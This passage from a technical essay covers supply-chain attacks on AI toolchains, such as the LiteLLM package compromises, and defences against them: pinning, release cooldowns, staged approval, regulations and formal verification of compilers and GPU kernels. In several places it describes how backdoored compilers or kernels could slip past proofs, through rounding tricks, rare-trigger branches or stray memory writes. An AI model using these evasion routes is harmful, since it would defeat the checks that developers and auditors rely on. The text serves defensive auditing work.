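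| Measure | March: direct upload with a stolen token | October: malicious release by the official system | Help in tracing victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on an exact earlier version | Stops it | Stops it | Shows who could have installed it |
| Requiring a signature | Stops it if the signing key is safe | Doesn't stop it | Little |
| Requiring a build attestation | Stops it, if the project already publishes them | Doesn't stop it | Identifies suspect builds |
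| Bill of materials | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Shows which products contain the package |
| Comparing with the public source | Stops it | Stops it, if somebody acts on the difference | Shows what the attacker added |
| Waiting a day | Stops it | Stops it | None |

Build records and bills of materials are valuable for tracing a compromise. Once LiteLLM knew that the intrusion had begun on 10 October, a complete set of build records would have let it list every release since then and check each one. A company with bills of materials for all its systems can search them for version 1.107.0 in minutes.

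According to Singh, the release also installed a program that contacted the attacker every hour to download and run new code. A record that a training machine once had version 1.107.0 therefore shows that the machine was exposed, but not what the attacker ran on it afterwards.

### Pinning, waiting and a second approver

Pinning means specifying an exact version of every package, preferably by its hash. It protects users from a malicious new release until they choose to upgrade, and it kept LiteLLM's official container image safe in March. But users who pin a version also keep its faults. LiteLLM later reported that every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a security flaw in the way it checks users' keys, so anyone who reacted to the March attack by staying on an earlier 1.82 release would have kept that flaw.

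Delayed adoption, or a "cooldown", means refusing any release younger than a certain age. The malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. Either would also have kept out LiteLLM 1.107.0, which PyPI stopped distributing after less than two hours. Since version 11, pnpm has imposed a one-day wait by default, though this default lets a newer release through if no older one meets the version requirement.

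We know about those attacks because somebody discovered them, and a quiet backdoor could easily go undetected for more than a week. Waiting works only because other people examine the release in the meantime. If every user waited, that work would be left to security companies that inspect new packages without deploying them. This is plausible, since Singh's analysis appeared on the day of the October release.

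The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. Attackers can use AI agents to work out from a published fix how to exploit the hole it closes, before users have upgraded (LiteLLM, 2026). LiteLLM now distributes its most urgent fixes privately first, which helps the customers with access but creates another release channel to protect. Users could exempt urgent fixes from the wait, but an attacker could then describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

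In October, a single intrusion defeated LiteLLM's two-person approval. A stronger version puts the approval somewhere the project's own administrators can't switch it off. npm now lets a project "stage" a release, and publishes it only after someone approves it with a second factor, such as a security key. A stolen GitHub token should not be enough to approve a release. Staging is less convenient for maintainers. Once a project has staged one release, an optional pnpm rule can block later releases that skip staging.

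Approval rules also slow urgent work, which is why LiteLLM had relaxed its own. A project with one maintainer can't have a second approver unless an outsider is willing to take on the role.

### Do any rules require a toolchain audit?

None of the main rules and commitments explicitly asks an outside auditor to examine a model's toolchain.

| Document | Who has to follow it | What it asks for | Status |
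|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A (United States) | Nobody; it is guidance for AI developers | Hashes or signatures for models; records of the libraries and pipelines behind them | Voluntary, published July 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of software and devices sold in the EU | Care in choosing components, a bill of materials, incident reports | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |
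| AI Act (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | Documentation of outside tools; protection against poisoned data and models | Originally due August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | An external auditor "to monitor model safety" | Voluntary, by 31 December 2026 |

The NIST document comes closest in substance. It adds advice on AI to an older guide to secure software development, which has a section on toolchains and suggests reproducible builds as one way to protect them. A developer who followed both carefully would have most of the records an auditor needs, but neither requires anyone to hire an auditor.

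The Cyber Resilience Act is legally binding and applies to commercial tools, such as a compiler sold in the EU. It requires a bill of materials to cover at least a product's "top-level" dependencies, the ones the product uses directly. That minimum could leave out LiteLLM in many products, because LiteLLM is often installed as a dependency of another package. The Act largely exempts free software that isn't supplied commercially, and it doesn't cover tools that a laboratory writes only for its own use. It also lets most manufacturers assess their own products.

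The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document how it used other companies' tools and pre-trained models. Suppliers of tools must agree in writing to give the provider the information and access it needs. But this duty doesn't apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools such as PyTorch, TVM and vLLM, which make up much of a typical toolchain. The provider remains responsible for the system even if these suppliers don't help.

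The accord is the only one of the four that promises an outside auditor for each company. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire one by the end of 2026. They also agreed to announce plans by then for internal controls, partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They agreed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

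The reported wording doesn't mention compilers, training libraries or evaluation tools. A company could still include them in the auditor's work. Nvidia's choice matters most because many other developers depend on its closed software and can't check it themselves. The promise to monitor model safety doesn't commit Nvidia to showing an auditor the source code.

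## Can the tools be proved correct?

Some tools can be proved correct, for some properties. A mathematical proof covers every input, not just those somebody tested, so it includes inputs with a trigger nobody knows about. A C compiler with a correctness proof has existed for about twenty years. Proofs about machine learning software are much newer, and most ignore rounding.

### Proving the compiler, or proving each compilation

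CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, is the standard example of proving a compiler correct once, for every program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software. Slightly simplified, its theorem is:

If CompCert turns source s into executable e, and s has no undefined behaviour, then everything e observably does is something s allows.

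"Observably" covers whether the program finishes and what it reads and writes. Undefined behaviour means errors, such as reading past the end of a list, whose results the C language does not define.

CompCert's proof has held up well. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fuzzed many C compilers and found that all of them sometimes produced wrong code. CompCert's few mistakes were in parts that the proof did not cover. But the proof took a lot of work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), it has eight times as many lines as the compiler, and its maintainers may have to repair it whenever they change the compiler.

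Translation validation checks each compilation separately, without proving the compiler itself correct. After the compiler has run, another program tries to prove that the executable does what the source code specifies. This proof can succeed even if the compiler contains bugs or a backdoor, as long as they did not affect the program being checked.

The 2009 proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, covered only the C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4. A later proof also covered the executable, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. If a compiler like Thompson's had tampered with seL4, the later proof would have failed, exposing the tampering without the need for diverse double-compiling.

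A validator sometimes can't prove that a correct compilation is correct, so a failure isn't proof of a bug. Somebody also has to rerun it for every new version. Validation still looks like the better choice for machine learning, where compilers change constantly and a developer needs to check only a few models. The two methods also work well together. In CompCert, an unproved program decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, and a proved checker then inspects the decision.

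### What a correct compiler may remove

Even a correct compiler can undo a security measure, as Vijay D'Silva, Mathias Payer and Dawn Song showed in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015). Suppose a program reads a password, uses it, and then overwrites it in memory with zeros. Because the program never reads the zeros, the compiler removes the overwriting step as unnecessary. The program's observable behaviour doesn't change, but the password stays in memory, where an attacker could find it.

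CompCert's theorem does not count leftover memory or running time as behaviour, so a compiler could satisfy it and still leave secrets in memory that the program was meant to erase. A programmer may also write code that takes equally long whatever the secret key is, but an optimisation that speeds up one case can let an attacker work out the key from the timing. Similarly, a proof that a compiled model gives the right answers would not show that the serving software had erased one user's text before handling the next user's request.

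### When two correct answers differ

CompCert can preserve floating-point results exactly because it keeps the order of operations that the programmer wrote. Deep learning compilers get much of their speed from changing that order, so a theorem promising identical results would simply be false. The toy model that Chen and colleagues gave a compiler shows why:

original: (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/1  
simplified: 0.1x + 0.2

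In algebra these are equal for every x. Now take x = 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. The nearest available numbers to 0.3 and 0.1 are about 0.3000000119 and 0.1000000015. Their difference, 0.2000000104, falls exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the usual rule for ties picks the upper one:

original: **0.2000000179**  
simplified: **0.2000000030**

With x = 1, both versions give 0.3000000119. A prover that insisted on identical results would reject the simplification, correctly but unhelpfully.

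One solution is to prove equality over the real numbers, as if the computer never rounded. The other is to prove a bound on the error. If x is between 0 and 1, every value in the example stays below one half, where a single rounding changes a number by at most 2⁻²⁶. The original rounds six times (three constants and three operations, since dividing by 1 is exact) and the simplified version four times. So

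|original − simplified| ≤ 10 × 2⁻²⁶ ≈ 0.00000015.

This is ten times the actual difference at x = 0, and the gap tends to widen in larger calculations. For a sum of n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the worst-case error is roughly n × 2⁻²⁴ times the total of their absolute values, or about 0.02 percent of that total when n is 4,096. A language model performs long chains of such sums. Real rounding errors partly cancel, but a proof has to cover the case where they all add up in the same direction.

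Most researchers therefore prove equality over the real numbers. This catches mistakes in logic but not Chen and colleagues' backdoor, which needs only normal rounding. Requiring a small error bound on the model's final scores would expose the backdoor, because it changes those scores, but a bound that tight is hard to prove for a sizeable network, even a clean one.

### Proofs about tensor programs

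A tensor is a table of numbers, possibly with more than two dimensions, and a tensor program is a series of operations on such tables. Compilers speed these programs up with rewrite rules, which replace one group of operations with another. In 2025 Jai Arora and colleagues built TensorRight, which proves that a rule is valid for tables of any size. It proved 115 of 175 rules from XLA, the compiler that dropped some of Claude's most likely tokens. *Axon* (2026) adapts the method for a compiler that searches for faster versions of a program, and it also treats every value as a real number. Proving the rules correct does not prove that the code that applies them, or the rest of the compiler, is correct.

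Other tools check how training software splits a model across machines. Suppose one machine would calculate 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. Two machines can do one multiplication each, giving 15 and 24, provided that the software then adds the results. In general, if a table A is cut into A₁ and A₂, and B is cut to match,

AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂.

If the software forgets the addition, the model trains on wrong numbers.

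*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) looks for such errors using equality saturation. The tool takes the single-machine and multi-machine computation graphs and repeatedly applies rules like the one above, grouping expressions it has shown to be equal. If both final outputs are in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. Otherwise, the tool highlights the operations that never merged to show engineers where to look.

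Another system, TrainVerify, also proves that a plan for splitting up the training matches the model's definition, according to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026). Its developers verified the plans for Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. These models are too large for TTrace's single-device reference, but TrainVerify can handle them because it only compares formulas, without running the model. TTrace, however, examines real calculations and can catch a faulty kernel, whereas a proof about the plan assumes that every operation in it works.

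An auditor should also look at a tool's assumptions. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) presents Dirigo, which checks whether two tensor programs are equivalent. Dirigo requires each program to follow the same sequence of steps whatever numbers it receives, and tests this by running the program several times on different inputs. This test is reasonable for code written in good faith, but a few runs would almost certainly miss a hidden branch like ImpNet's.

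### Proving a GPU kernel

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, worked at a lower level, on the kernels that run on the GPU. AI agents now write many of these kernels, faster than experts can check them. LARK has language models write a proof that a kernel matches its PyTorch definition, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, tests every step. In simplified form, the theorem is:

For every input x and every starting memory state that contains x, the kernel finishes without a fault and its output equals the PyTorch result.

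LARK first proves that the kernel has no data races. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a "barrier" makes them wait for one another. If a programmer leaves a barrier out, one thread may overwrite a number before another has read it. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a kernel of about 300 lines that is missing a single barrier. On a particular GPU, the read may always happen before the overwrite, so the kernel can pass every test.

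Next, a language model divides the kernel into segments, and LARK requires a proof that the divided version is equivalent to the original. The models then prove that the segments together produce the PyTorch result.

| What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| 12 single operations, such as matrix multiplication | The best of four smaller language models proved 10 in two GPU languages and 9 in a third |
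| 5 combined operations, such as attention | Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 5; the best smaller model proved 1 |
| 42 proved kernels with one error planted in each | LARK rejected all 42 |
| 10 kernels from open-source projects, including vLLM and SGLang | LARK proved 9 and rejected 1 for a data race |

The rejected kernel computes probabilities in llm.c, a small training program. One thread reads a number that another may be changing at that moment. This is a real race, but it does no harm because the kernel discards the number. The researchers adapted the kernels before proving anything, so the nine successful proofs apply only to the adapted versions. In nine of the ten kernels, the changes slightly altered what the code means, for instance by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. Each successful proof used between 62 and 529 million tokens of input.

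LARK is especially useful for finding backdoors because its theorem covers every input. If a kernel changed its output in response to a trigger, it would not match the PyTorch definition, and the proof would fail however rare the trigger was. But LARK treats memory as unlimited and checks only the locations where the output should appear, so a malicious kernel could pass by producing the right output while also writing somewhere it shouldn't. *ProofWright* (2025) describes a system that does try to prove the absence of illegal memory access, along with thread safety and equivalence.

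LARK also ignores rounding and overflow. This is a serious omission, as the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities shows:

pᵢ = e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + … + e^xₙ).

Softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, should turn two scores of 100 into two probabilities of one half. But e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, and the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A kernel that follows the formula literally divides infinity by infinity, which is undefined. Good kernels avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from every score. The two methods are equivalent over the real numbers, so a proof that ignores overflow would hold for either.

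*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) addresses this by reasoning about floating-point numbers directly. It reports faults in AI-written kernels that both ordinary tests and proofs over real numbers or integers had missed. Until such methods are common, a developer needs both a proof like LARK's and numerical tests.

### How AI has changed the cost

Formal proof used to take far too much work for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares the 20 person-years that experts spent on seL4 with a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Anthropic did the project with a company called Theorem.

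EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that each of 239 compiled programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. Each program, called an entry point, is small and feeds arbitrary data into part of a library. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no fuzzer could try them all. The programs are single-threaded, have a fixed amount of memory, and run on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

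The comparison with seL4 slightly overstates what Claude's proofs establish. The seL4 proof shows that the program does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that programs don't crash. A library that returned wrong answers without crashing could pass this check, and such bugs are the main worry in a toolchain audit.

The project has little direct bearing on machine learning so far. EconoTimes mentions no machine learning library among the 123, and the conditions exclude multi-threaded programs and GPU code, and therefore most training software. A data pipeline might well use one of the libraries to open files, but the proof covers the RISC-V executable, and a standard PC processor would run a different one.

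*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a project closer in ambition to seL4. Google DeepMind's agents verified security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, working on its unmodified machine code for Arm processors. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, but they don't need to read the proof.

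### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

A language model that could be wrong or even have a backdoor of its own can still be used to certify other software, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying, no matter who found the factors. A formal proof spells out every step, and the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a small set of rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

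A dishonest author could still assume the conclusion or prove a different statement. Lean lets authors skip a step with a placeholder and add their own assumptions. LARK therefore accepts a proof only if it has no placeholders and uses only Lean's standard assumptions. The statement to prove comes from fixed definitions and the task, not from the agent that writes the proof. Similarly, DeepMind's system accepts a proof only if it matches a specification that people have approved.

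The checker could have a bug too, but it is small enough for experts to study closely. Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of its checker, written in different programming languages, and anyone can submit another. Running one proof through several checkers is similar to diverse double-compiling. A false proof would pass every checker only if it exploited a mistake they all shared.

### What is left to trust

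The specification is the hardest part to get right, because a proof can be valid and still be about the wrong thing. Lean's developers describe an AI system that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved, for data within a size limit, that

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

A program whose compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem without making anything smaller. The converted library also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which is better evidence that it works. The problem is worse for a machine learning model, because nobody knows how to write a complete specification of good behaviour. A proof can show only that a compiled model matches the original, including any backdoor the original learned.

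The formal description of a program may also differ from the program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude describe a software toolkit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They call this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't settle whether the code is correct, since any proof is about Claude's description. For kernels, LARK reduces this risk by using a fixed translator, which turns its reading of each kernel back into text and requires the result to match the original byte for byte. But an AI agent wrote LARK's formal version of the PyTorch definitions, and tests are the only evidence that this version is accurate.

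A verified program still depends on other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need. The fault let the program write past the end of a block of memory.

Proving the executable itself leaves less to trust. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a program for standard PC processors from start to finish as it runs on Linux. The proof includes the standard C library inside the executable and doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

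For NVIDIA's GPUs, LARK's proof goes no lower than PTX, which NVIDIA's closed-source tool must then turn into machine code. The theorem would still hold if that tool added a backdoor. LARK's developers compared their model of each operation with a real GPU on random numbers, which would catch a common error but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. They also had to assume that the chip works as designed.
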